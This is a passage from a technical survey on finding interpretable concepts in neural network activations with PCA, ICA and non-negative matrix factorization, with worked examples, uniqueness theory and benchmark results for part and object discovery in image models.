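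Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and its ordering of the roles correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The models' default assistant persona lay close to one end. Later components were less similar across models. For the third component, the correlation was 0.56 between two of the models, and the remaining model's component was almost unrelated to either.

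The first component appeared in three separately trained models, which is good evidence of a shared distinction. But its rank depends on which characters the experimenters chose. On ordinary chat responses, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. Lu and colleagues advise against assuming that the first component of another model means the same thing. They recommend defining the axis directly, by subtracting the average role activation from the average assistant activation.

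### From uncorrelated to independent codes

ICA assumes that codes are independent, so that knowing how much fur an image contains gives no information about how much grass it contains. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, which PCA codes already are. Two codes can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, for example if both tend to be large, with either sign, in the same images.

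The computation begins by dividing each column of the PCA code by its standard deviation. This is called whitening. The result, Z, has uncorrelated columns of variance 1, and it keeps these properties under any rotation. ICA searches for the rotation R that makes the columns of U = ZR as non-Gaussian as possible. With Q and Σ cut down to the k retained components, the matching dictionary is

V = Q Σ R / √n

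Σ stretches the directions by different amounts, so the columns of V need not be perpendicular. ICA can therefore recover the fur and grass directions that PCA mixed together.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) explain in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that the reason for seeking non-Gaussian columns is the central limit theorem. Sums of independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a direction that mixes fur and grass should look more Gaussian than one that follows fur alone. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a feature that is usually near zero but occasionally strong.

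The standard algorithm is FastICA. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, write its update for one direction w as

w_new = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

Here z is a row of Z written as a column, E is the average over all rows, g is a chosen non-linear function and g′ is its derivative. The algorithm rescales w_new to length 1 and repeats the update until w converges. To find several directions, it also makes them perpendicular in the whitened space after each update, so that they don't all converge to the same one.

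When g(x) = x³ and the coordinate axes are two independent sources with the same excess kurtosis κ, the update turns (w_1, w_2) into (κw_1³, κw_2³). The mixed direction (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.512κ, 0.216κ), which rescales to (0.92, 0.39) if κ is positive. A second update and rescaling gives (0.997, 0.075), which is almost entirely the first source.

If both sources are Gaussian, κ is zero and the update returns (0, 0) from any starting point. Changing g doesn't help, because the two terms of the update cancel for Gaussian data. FastICA therefore cannot resolve the ambiguity between Gaussian concepts.

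Two of the objections to PCA also apply to ICA. It centres the data, so it loses a dog's head that never varies, and it can produce negative codes.

Superposition is a further problem, because ICA returns at most p concept vectors for a layer of p units, however many features the layer represents. This is because R is square, with one column for each whitened dimension, and there are at most p of these. The missing features can also distort the vectors that ICA returns. In the earlier example, red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the colours vary independently and follow the same distribution, the variance is already equal in all directions, so ICA must return two perpendicular vectors, at most one of which can match a colour. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction of the plane, so ICA cannot use it to distinguish the colour directions from those between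 them.

### Word and image embeddings

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied FastICA to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. The word "ferrari" had large values on two of the axes FastICA found, one whose top words were about cars and another associated with Italy. To measure coherence, they added an intruder to the top five words of each axis and compared its distance from the top words with the distances among the top words. A score of 1 would mean that the intruder was no farther away. ICA scored 1.57 and PCA 1.13. Both methods whitened the embeddings and differed only by a rotation, so ICA's higher score must have come from choosing that rotation by non-Gaussianity.

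Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, on the language model BERT's embeddings of 100,000 word occurrences, and on the penultimate layers of five image models. After they reordered the axes to find the best matches, many axes had similar meanings across languages and between words and images. PCA axes matched much less well.

Their translation test suggests that the structure overlaps only partly across languages, although they call it universal. Using embeddings trained separately for each language, ICA ranked the correct translation of an English word first in 19.5% of cases, averaged over five languages, compared with 0.9% for PCA and 84.7% for a linear map fitted to known translation pairs. ICA still scored 18.6% after they distorted each language's embeddings with a random matrix, because whitening removes all of this distortion except a rotation.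 Matching the axes across languages also required known translations.

### Independent components in language models

Liu and colleagues borrowed ICA from brain imaging, where researchers use it to find regions that become active together. They treated the units of a language model as locations in a brain and applied ICA to the outputs of its multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that transform each word's activations separately. They used 100 texts from each of several datasets to obtain ten templates, which are groups of units that are active together. They then applied ICA to another 100 texts one at a time and counted the components whose overlap with a template (shared units divided by all units in either group) exceeded 0.2.

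One template had 208 matches among encyclopedia texts in GPT-2, the smallest of the three models. In ChatGLM3-6B, the largest, there were only 19 matches across all ten templates and four types of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them. They did not test this, and the counts are equally consistent with the groups not recurring in larger models. They also report that disabling certain groups, typically less than 2% of the units, severely harmed performance. *FNF* (2026) uses a similar form of ICA to compare groups of units and determine whether two language models belong to the same family.

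*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a larger test of whether people can interpret the components. Liu and Han collected a million residual stream activations per layer from each of three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Each activation belonged to one token, which is a word or part of a word.

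Standard FastICA converged for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers, partly because some tokens have extremely large activations. Scaling every row to length 1 raised the number to 8 but discarded information about activation strength. Accepting a layer when 95% of its components had converged raised the number to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

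They then drew 50 converged components at random from each model and labelled the end of each with the strongest response. They gave 142 of the 150 a label, 127 with high confidence. One component in GPT-2 responded to advice about video games, including a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage, but hardly at all to a similar sentence about a team overwhelmed by its workload. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels with new prompts, some meant to activate the component and some not, and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partially supported. This is much stronger evidence than a list of top examples, because the test could have shown a label to be wrong. But the audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show how many PCA components or random directions an expert could have labelled with the same effort.

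Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needed to respond. Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need less, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Because ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, it may find features tied to particular words or short phrases more easily than features that depend on longer passages. Features tied to words or short phrases are also easier for people to label.

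ICA can return at most 2,304 components per layer of Gemma 2 2B, because the model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. One of the public sparse autoencoders that Liu and Han used for comparison has about 16,000 concept vectors for a single layer of the same model. They propose ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer before training a larger dictionary, and suggest variants that allow more components than dimensions as a next step.

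## Non-negative matrix factorization and when its answer is unique

PCA and ICA reconstruct some activations by subtracting one concept from another. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) prevents this by requiring every entry of U and V to be zero or positive. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, drew wide attention to the method with an experiment on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. They used k-means, PCA and NMF to fit 49 vectors each to the pixel values. The k-means vectors were whole faces, and some of the PCA vectors looked like distorted faces. The NMF vectors were mouths, noses and other parts of faces, in several positions and shapes.

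### Why forbidding subtraction favours parts

The effect depends on zeros in the data. If unit j has an activation of zero for input i, an exact factorization must produce that zero as a sum:

0 = u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2 + … + u_ik v_jk

If a unit is zero on an input, every term in the sum for that unit must be zero, because no term can be negative. Each concept is therefore either absent from the input or has no weight on the unit. In the three-row example, unit 3 is zero for the dog, so every concept in the dog photograph must have zero weight on unit 3. SVD can produce the same zero as 1 − 1, by adding "everything" to "dog rather than lawn", which both have nonzero weight on unit 3.

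Lee and Seung also factorized the word counts of encyclopedia articles into 200 vectors. The word "lead" had a large weight in two of them, one with "metal" and "copper" and the other with "person" and "rules". A polysemantic unit can likewise have weight in two concept vectors, and the other active units then determine which concept gets the larger code.

A ReLU layer has no negative outputs, so NMF applies to it directly, as Collins and colleagues point out. Layers with negative outputs need a variant such as semi-NMF. ReLU also turns every negative input into zero. Pooling removes many of these zeros, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero at all 49 grid positions. If a channel had a 90% chance of being zero at each position, independently of the others, its average would be zero for only 0.6% of images. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real share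 is probably higher, but pooled crops still give NMF fewer zeros than single positions do.

### Fitting one factor at a time

CRAFT notes that finding the best U and V together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is also non-convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the error but a very different answer would. With either U or V fixed, finding the other is a convex problem called non-negative least squares, whose local minima are all equally good. Most algorithms therefore alternate between updating U and updating V.

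Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave update rules that are very easy to program. In the present notation they are

U ← U × (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V × (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

where × and / work entry by entry. The rules are a form of gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. They never make a positive entry negative, because they only multiply it by a non-negative number.

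In this example of one update, V is fixed at "dog" (2, 1, 0) and "lawn" (0, 1, 2), and the code for the dog photograph starts at (1, 1). The reconstruction is (2, 2, 2), with a squared error of 5. The numerators are the dot products of the photograph's row, (2, 1, 0), with the two concept vectors, which are 5 and 1. The denominators are the dot products of the reconstruction with the same vectors, which are both 6. Multiplying each entry of the code by its ratio gives (5/6, 1/6), or about (0.83, 0.17), and reduces the squared error to about 0.22.

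The correct code is (1, 0), but the second entry never reaches zero. It falls from 0.17 to 0.10 to 0.07, and after 100 updates it is still about 0.002. An entry that starts at zero stays at zero. If the code for "dog on lawn" (2, 2, 2) starts at (1, 0), the updates stop at (1.2, 0) with a squared error of 4.8, although (1, 1) would fit perfectly. Lee and Seung prove only that the error never rises. This example contradicts their stronger claim that the rules are guaranteed to find at least a local optimum. Starting with positive entries avoids the problem here.

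Coordinate descent changes one entry, or one block of entries, at a time and moves it directly to its best value with everything else fixed. For one entry of a code, with a the row of activations and â its current reconstruction, the rule is

u_j ← max(0, u_j + (a·v_j − â·v_j) / (v_j·v_j))

Starting again from (1, 1), the dog's code becomes (0.8, 0.04) after one pass and (0.992, 0.0016) after a second. The method can also set entries to exactly zero and raise them later. Fel and colleagues report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, uses block coordinate descent and starts from a randomized SVD.

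An SVD has entries of both signs, so the usual procedure splits each component into its positive and negative parts. In the example, the component "dog rather than lawn" has the vector (1, 0, −1) and the codes (1, −1, 0). Its positive parts are the vector (1, 0, 0) with codes (1, 0, 0), and its negative parts, with their signs reversed, are (0, 0, 1) with codes (0, 1, 0). The procedure keeps whichever pair is larger, and here they are equal. Starting from these pairs makes runs more repeatable and often shorter, but the algorithm can still end in a poor local minimum. The multiplicative rules also require replacing the zeros with small positive numbers.

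### Coding a new input

Once the dictionary is fitted, the analyst codes a new photograph by keeping V fixed and solving

minimize ‖a − uVᵀ‖² over u ≥ 0

If the new activations are (3, 1, 0), ordinary least squares with "dog" and "lawn" gives the code (1.417, −0.083), while non-negative least squares gives (1.4, 0). Replacing the negative entry with zero would leave the other entry slightly wrong, so each input requires its own small optimization, whereas PCA requires only one matrix multiplication.

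When the dictionary is fixed, finding the code for an input is a convex problem. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, the solution is unique, so the same input always gets the same code. CRAFT uses this step to compute codes for whole photographs with a dictionary fitted to crops, and differentiates through it to draw its heat maps.

### Two dictionaries that fit perfectly

The rows (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2) determine "dog" and "lawn" up to order and scale. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022), an exact factorization into two concepts is unique if and only if each column of U has a positive entry where the other column has a zero, and the same holds for V. This example meets both conditions because each concept appears in a photograph without the other, only "dog" uses unit 1, and only "lawn" uses unit 3.

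Now suppose that the layer responds to a dog with (2, 1, 1) and to a lawn with (1, 1, 2). The dog on a lawn is then (3, 2, 3). No entry of V is zero, so the test fails. Subtracting half of the lawn vector from the dog vector gives (1.5, 0.5, 0), which has no negative entries and is therefore an admissible concept vector. Together with its mirror image, (0, 0.5, 1.5), it also reconstructs all three rows perfectly:

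| Row of A | Code with (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) | Code with (1.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| dog (2, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| lawn (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| dog on lawn (3, 2, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

Subtracting any fraction smaller than half also works, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error. The choice of dictionary affects the explanation. The two photographs with the highest codes for (0, 0.5, 1.5) both show a lawn, so an analyst would probably label that vector "lawn" and then report lawn in the photograph that has none.

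An additional penalty can select one answer. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) mentions two methods that use one, sparse NMF and minimum-volume NMF. Minimum-volume NMF favours the narrowest cone that contains the data, which here is the cone generated by (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). A penalty that encourages zeros in V would favour the other dictionary.

### Conditions for uniqueness

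*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes the problem geometrically. The concept cone must contain every row of A and stay within the region where all coordinates are non-negative. The dictionary is unique when only one cone with k edges meets both requirements. When the rows are far from the region's boundary, many such cones are possible.

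A matrix with only positive entries can have a unique non-negative factorization when the dictionary has fewer concepts than units. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 6 × 6 example with three concepts, where the zeros that make the factorization unique are in U and V. Donoho and Stodden conclude that uniqueness requires the data to contain zeros, or values arbitrarily close to zero, but their argument uses as many concepts as units.

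The best-known condition on the factors is separability. U is separable if every concept has at least one input that contains only that concept. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to remote sensing, where researchers assume that each material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. V is separable if every concept has a unit that belongs to no other concept. The factorization is unique if both factors are separable, but Gillis and Rajkó noted that most data sets don't meet this condition.

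The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. It requires inputs that lack each concept and contain varied mixtures of the others, but no input has to contain a single concept alone. Formally, the non-negative combinations of the rows of U must include every vector x with

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) · ‖x‖

and a technical requirement excludes borderline cases. Uniqueness follows if U and V both meet the condition. Unfortunately, checking it is NP-hard in general.

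An analyst who assumes that pure inputs exist can drop most of the requirements on V. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms that find rows of A that are not non-negative combinations of other rows. In the ambiguous example, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) pass this check, and (3, 2, 3) fails because it is their sum. The algorithm returns the two rows that pass as the only answer, although plain NMF allows infinitely many. According to *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020), such algorithms run in polynomial time if one factor is separable and the columns of the other are linearly independent.

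### Whether activations meet the conditions

The codes are more likely than the other factor to meet either condition. They have one row per grid position, so even a small set of photographs gives thousands of rows, and many of these may come from positions that show only grass or only fur. *Recovering Joint Probability* notes that having more rows makes a random code matrix more likely to come close to either condition. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* says the codes should be sufficiently scattered in typical applications because they are sparse, but that both factors are unlikely to be.

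In a network, V is separable only if every concept has a private unit, meaning one that no other concept uses. Polysemantic units make this harder, though ten concepts in a layer of 512 channels need only ten private channels. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of concepts k grows, and it is impossible to meet when there are more concepts than units, as superposition predicts for the full set of features.

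A concept that appears in every row prevents a unique factorization, even in a small dictionary. Gillis and Rajkó state a necessary condition for uniqueness at any k: the set of inputs that contain one concept must not include all the inputs that contain another. A dog's head that appears in every photograph violates this condition. NMF can spread the head over the other concepts, whereas PCA removes it by centring. Cropping the photographs helps because some crops leave the head out.

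Donoho and Stodden's own test shows the effect. They drew 256 stick figures with a fixed torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions, and ran Lee and Seung's algorithm with 16 vectors. It recovered all 16 limb positions, but several had a faint torso attached. Adding a 17th vector for the torso would not make the answer unique, because adding a little torso to the vector for one arm position and lowering the torso's code in the images with that position would leave the product UVᵀ unchanged.

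Real activations never equal UVᵀ exactly. Laurberg and colleagues prove that if the noise-free matrix has a unique factorization, sufficiently small noise changes the best-fitting factors only slightly. The theorem does not apply when the noise-free factorization is not unique. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) argue in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that methods for discovering concepts should come with a proof that they can recover known concepts, and stress how strict the necessary conditions are. In practice, it may be enough for some columns of a factor to be unique. Gillis and Rajkó show that this is possible even when other columns are not unique, and they provide an algorithm that checks for it.

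### Choosing the number of concepts

In the original three-row example, k = 1 gives the vector (1, 1, 1), or "everything", with a reconstruction error of 43%. The error is zero for both k = 2 and k = 3, but at k = 3 the dictionary is no longer unique. V can consist of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which makes every concept a single unit, or of the three rows of A, which makes every photograph its own concept.

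Collins and colleagues varied k on a set of photographs of a gymnast. With k = 1, the heat map covered most of her body. With k = 2 it separated her midsection from her limbs, k = 3 distinguished arms from legs, and k = 4 added the beam. They warn that k = 1 may select the background instead of the object. NMF doesn't enforce the hierarchy this sequence suggests, because increasing k can change all the concept vectors, whereas PCA keeps its existing vectors and adds another.

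No formula gives the right k for a real layer. A reasonable procedure is to fit several values, find where the error starts to fall slowly, and use each concept's highest-ranked images to check whether it mixes unrelated things or nearly duplicates another concept. The error of PCA without centring, for the same k, is a lower bound on NMF's error. A large gap between the two means either that the non-negativity constraint raises the error substantially for this layer or that the NMF algorithm has stopped in a poor local minimum.

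### Why results vary between runs

Different random starts can lead to different local minima. The remedy is to run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest error, as Laurberg and colleagues did with 100 starts of 500 iterations each. If several runs reach the same low error with clearly different concept vectors, the factorization is probably not unique, and more runs won't fix that. A fixed start from the SVD would hide this by returning the same answer each time. A new sample of images or crops can also change the result, even when the algorithm and its start are fixed.

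### Does NMF always find parts?

Lee and Seung wrote that non-negativity may not be sufficient to learn parts when objects are photographed from very different viewpoints or have many moving parts. For faces, the result depends on the photographs. Fu and colleagues again obtained facial parts from 13,232 photographs with k = 49, but on some other collections NMF is known to produce vectors that resemble whole faces.

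Even data built from parts can have more than one exact factorization. Laurberg and colleagues use the 4 × 4 matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) to show that factorizations can be unrelated when k exceeds the rank of the data, which is 3 here. Each row can also be read as an image of a figure with two limbs, each in one of two positions. Units 1 and 4 mark the positions of one limb, and units 2 and 3 mark those of the other. The matrix then meets all of Donoho and Stodden's conditions for recovering parts: the images are sums of non-negative parts, every limb position has its own unit, and all combinations occur. But with k = 4, the matrix can be factored exactly using either the four limb positions or the four whole images as parts. Donoho and Stodden's theorem, as they state it, therefore has exceptions.

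Parts of a face are regions of pixels, while a concept vector in a network is a pattern over channels. Zeros in V limit the vector to certain channels but do not determine where the concept appears in the photograph. Collins and colleagues' heat maps can pick out a leg or a torso because each row of A comes from one grid position and the network responds differently to legs and torsos.

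## Finding objects and parts in convolutional networks

NMF on raw pixels works best when the photographs line up, because each pixel is a fixed place in the frame. Collins and colleagues avoided this restriction with deep feature factorization (DFF), which factorizes a matrix of a trained classifier's activations with one row per grid position. A gymnast's leg can then count as the same part wherever it appears in the frame. They used DFF to study what a network has learned and to locate objects and their parts, a task with annotated benchmarks.

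### One dictionary for many photographs

The analyst stacks the positions from all the photographs into a single matrix A, runs NMF with a chosen k, and reshapes each column of the code U into one heat map per photograph.

Suppose two photographs each have a 2 × 2 grid of activations. The first shows a dog at the top left, with activations (2, 1, 0), and the second shows a dog at the bottom right with a stronger response, (4, 2, 0). The other six positions show lawn, (0, 1, 2). NMF on the eight stacked rows returns "dog" and "lawn", and the "dog" column of U is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). The first four entries are the first photograph's map, and the last four are the second's. Because the photographs share one dictionary, a high code in either map refers to the same vector. If the analyst factorized each photograph separately, she would then need to match the vectors of one with those of the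 other.

A shared dictionary only helps if the network responds similarly to the same part in different photographs. It did in Collins and colleagues' examples, where the maps marked a gymnast's legs in several positions and matched elephants photographed from different sides. Unlike the class maps of Zhou and colleagues, a DFF map does not belong to any output class, so it can pick out things the classifier has no class for, such as the parts of the Taj Mahal, which DFF separated using only five photographs. The computation is also fast, as NMF with k = 5 processed more than 6,000 photographs at once on one graphics card, in under a millisecond each.

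### Coarse maps and how they affect the scores

Most of the experiments used VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier whose last convolutional layer has one position for every 16 × 16 block of pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph therefore gives a 14 × 14 heat map, and enlarging it by interpolation smooths it without adding detail. For this reason, Collins and colleagues also report results after refining the maps with a conditional random field (CRF). The CRF labels each pixel by weighing the heat map's value there against a penalty for giving different labels to nearby pixels that look alike. The sharper edges come from the photograph rather than the activations, so the unrefined scores describe the network better.

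Most of these experiments use intersection over union (IoU) as the score, which is the area shared by a mask and an annotated region divided by the total area they cover. To turn heat maps into masks, Collins and colleagues set a pixel to zero if its value was below the 75th percentile for that concept across the whole set. This normally leaves about a quarter of all pixels, whatever the size of the part. A part that covers 5% of the pixels can therefore score at most about 20%, even if the mask contains all of it.

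The labelling rule is less strict, because a part counts as belonging to a concept if the masks cover more than half of it, and the IoU compares the masks with all such parts combined. A concept that mixes an elephant's torso, back and head is therefore scored against all three together, so a high score does not show that the concept matches any single named part.

### Gymnasts, elephants and monuments

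iCoseg is a collection of 38 sets of photographs, each showing the same objects on a single occasion. Collins and colleagues chose five sets and annotated the parts themselves. For the gymnast, the vector for the torso and waist scored 35% at k = 2, and the other vector, which combined arms, legs and head, scored 20%. At k = 3, the legs had their own vector, with 33%. At k = 4 the torso and waist reached 40% and the legs 37%, while the vector that picked out the beam was presumably the one labelled "background", with 14%.

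They also measured how the average match with individual parts changed with k, the layer and the network. The best k was usually between 3 and 5. This partly reflects the annotations. A larger k can separate a thigh from an ankle where the annotators marked only "leg", which lowers the score even though the finer division may be real. Scores differed clearly between blocks of layers in VGG-19, and also varied between runs of NMF from different starting points.

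Networks in the VGG family scored about the same, but ResNet-101 scored distinctly lower. Collins and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that ResNet-101's last grid is only 7 × 7 for a photograph of the usual size, so its maps are twice as coarse in each direction as those of VGG-19. If that is the reason, the lower score would be weak evidence about how ResNet-101 represents parts.

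With k = 1, DFF produces one map per photograph, so it can be compared with methods that separate a whole object from its background. The table gives the IoU for each set in percent. It also includes *SCOPS* (2019), a later method that trains a network to segment parts. For this test, *SCOPS* trained its network on the same five sets.

| Method | Elephants | Taj Mahal | Pyramids | Gymnast | Statue of Liberty |
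|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method for each set | 75 | 91 | 57 | 94 | 94 |
| DFF | 65 | 41 | 57 | 43 | 49 |
| DFF with CRF | 76 | 51 | 70 | 52 | 62 |
| *SCOPS* with CRF | 81.5 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 65.7 |

Collins and colleagues call their results comparable with those of the earlier methods. That is fair for the elephants and the pyramids, but on the other three sets DFF was at least 32 points behind the best earlier method, even with refinement. However, DFF could divide the object into parts, which the earlier methods could not, and it needed no training beyond the classifier's own.

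### Drawing boxes around objects

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a harder benchmark because its photographs often contain several objects of different classes. Collins and colleagues used 20 sets, one per class, with 69 to 2,008 photographs each. They ran DFF with k = 1 on each set and drew a box around the largest connected region of each mask. The score, CorLoc, is the percentage of boxes that overlap an annotated box with an IoU above 0.5.

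DFF's mean CorLoc was 42.87, or 43.51 with the CRF, compared with 41.97 for the best earlier method, which clustered a network's channels with k-means. With the CRF, DFF scored higher than that method on ten classes, lower on nine and the same on one. It scored 23 points higher on dining tables and 20 higher on dogs, but 15 lower on bicycles and 12 lower on boats. It scored only 8 on chairs. These results are good evidence that a simple method could match specialised ones in 2018, but not that it was clearly better.

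### Parts of animals and vehicles

PASCAL-Parts adds part annotations to a later edition of the same benchmark. For cows and horses, Collins and colleagues ran DFF with k = 3 and named the concept vectors by looking at the heat maps of five photographs out of about 140. They compared DFF's IoU, in percent, with that of a supervised model with built-in assumptions about the size, hierarchy and symmetry of parts.

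| Part | Supervised model | DFF | DFF with CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow: head | 41.55 | 40.53 | 45.20 |
| Cow: neck and torso | 60.98 | 59.48 | 58.87 |
| Cow: leg | 30.98 | 21.57 | 24.60 |
| Horse: head | 47.21 | 28.85 | 31.05 |
| Horse: neck and torso | 66.74 | 54.77 | 53.18 |
| Horse: leg | 38.18 | 28.94 | 28.81 |

On cows, DFF nearly matched the supervised model except on legs, and after refinement it did better on heads. On horses it was 9 to 18 points behind. The small labelling effort is probably the more useful result, because someone who looks at five photographs and names three vectors gets approximate part masks for all the other photographs.

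Results on five more classes show several ways DFF can fail. A single concept vector can select the background or only part of the object. With k = 1, the vector for cats matched the head and neck, and the vector for motorbikes matched the wheels. With k = 3, two vectors for motorbikes marked the top and bottom of the wheel, which the annotations do not distinguish.

The vector for aeroplane wheels located them consistently but scored only 2%. Collins and colleagues attribute the low score to the coarse maps. The thresholding rule also limits the score, which could be at most 4% for wheels that cover 1% of the pixels.

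These classes also weaken the claim that raising k reveals a hierarchy. In the motorbike set, where 60% of the photographs include a person, a vector for "person" appears at k = 2, disappears at k = 3 and returns at k = 4. In a hierarchy, a concept would stay or split into smaller concepts as k grew.

### Who first applied NMF to activations?

Researchers looked for object parts inside trained networks before anyone factorized the activations. *Neural Activation Constellations* (2015) used each channel of a convolutional layer as a possible detector for one part. At least two groups had already proposed applying NMF to the activations of a pre-trained network when Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had.

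The earlier of the two was Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann (2017), in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, a workshop paper from July 2017. DFF appeared at a conference in September 2018, after a preprint in June. Kolouri and colleagues even used the same layer of VGG-19 as the iCoseg experiments. Their version, elastic NMF, adds penalties on large entries to the squared error:

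½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + γλ(‖U‖₁ + ‖V‖₁) + ½γ(1 − λ)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

Here ‖U‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in U, γ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and λ sets the balance between the two kinds. The absolute-value penalty tends to make entries exactly zero.

They factorized one photograph at a time, with k = 5 or 7, so they needed another way to match parts between photographs. They enlarged each column of U to the size of the photograph, used a blob detector to find compact bright regions, and cut these out as patches. They then ran the patches through the network, averaged each channel at five depths to get 1,472 numbers per patch, and clustered the results. Some clusters contained car wheels, others hands, hats or construction cranes.

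The number of patches from each cluster in a photograph provided new features for classification. Adding these to VGG-19's own features raised accuracy from 85.18% to 91.49% on six classes related to driving, and from 62.47% to 73.21% on 196 types of car. Three ResNets each gained less than one percentage point on the driving classes, so the large improvement may depend on starting from a weaker network.

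*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed in March 2018 and applied NMF to the activations of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, to reduce thousands of activations to a few groups that a person could inspect. It reported that these groups seemed more independent and meaningful than those from factorizations without the non-negativity constraint, but did not measure this. It fitted new groups for every image, whereas DFF showed that photographs can share groups, at least when they show the same kind of object. DFF's main advance over these two works was to factorize many photographs jointly and test the results against annotated parts.

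The idea was clearly in the air. In June 2018, the month of the DFF preprint, Saini and Papalexakis (2018), in *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, described a coupled NMF that factorizes the input images and several layers together. With one row per image, D for the pixels and A_j for layer j, it solves

minimize ‖D − UPᵀ‖² + ‖A_1 − UV_1ᵀ‖² + ‖A_2 − UV_2ᵀ‖² + … over non-negative U, P and V_j

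The layers have separate dictionaries but share the code U, so each concept has both a pattern of pixels in P and a pattern of units in each V_j. Each row covers a whole image, which ties the patterns to positions, as in the flattened arrangement of Kim and colleagues.

Saini and Papalexakis trained a small network on 25% to 100% of a dataset of handwritten digits. At the same k, the factorization error was lower when the network had less training data. They concluded that poorly trained networks compress their inputs into fewer dimensions. But they measured the error in absolute terms, so smaller activations would also have lowered it. *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same kind of model to look for concepts across layers.

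### Self-supervised transformers

*Motion-supervised Co-Part Segmentation* (2020) objects that DFF cannot process a single test image because it must factorize all the images at once. This is true of the original procedure but not of NMF in general. To process a new image, later users of the method keep V fixed and compute only the new image's coefficients.

Much recent work on finding objects and parts uses vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. DINO and its successors learn these vectors without labels, by training the network to produce consistent outputs for altered versions of the same image. The patches take the place of the grid positions in a convolutional network, but their vectors can have negative entries, so ordinary NMF does not apply directly.

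*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses k-means instead, and its results show that coarse grids are still a problem. Of 26,459 patches on annotated objects, 21.9% contained pixels from more than one part. Patches nearer to a boundary between parts also tended to match any single part less clearly. The correlation between a patch's distance from the boundary and the margin between its best and second-best matches was a moderate 0.36.

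The Part-DINO method divides a photograph into regions along edges in its brightness, averages the DINO vectors within each region, and clusters the averages. As with the CRF in DFF, the pixels mainly determine the boundaries, and information about what each region shows comes mainly from the network.

Rawlekar and colleagues measured agreement with annotated parts by normalized mutual information, where 0 means no relation and 100 means a perfect match. With 16 parts, Part-DINO scored 65.45 on birds, compared with 56.92 for clustering the patches directly. On faces, the scores were 41.04 and 1.99. The best methods with dataset-specific training reached 79.00 on birds and 77.43 on faces, so clustering a frozen network's vectors is convenient but scores well below them.

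For whole objects, *DINOv3* (2025) reports a CorLoc of 61.1 on VOC 2007 for a small DINO model, and *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports 68.5. Both scores are far above DFF's 43.51, but DFF looks for what photographs of one class have in common, whereas these tests involve finding objects of any class. The gap between the two DINO scores suggests that the choice of features and procedure matters a lot. *DINOv3* used each model's output vectors, although earlier work had got its best results from different vectors inside the last attention layer.

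*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* improves object discovery in two later models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, by rescaling their activations along a small set of directions in activation space (62 for one model and 13 for the other). Rescaling along the same number of random directions did not improve object discovery.

### Tissue slides

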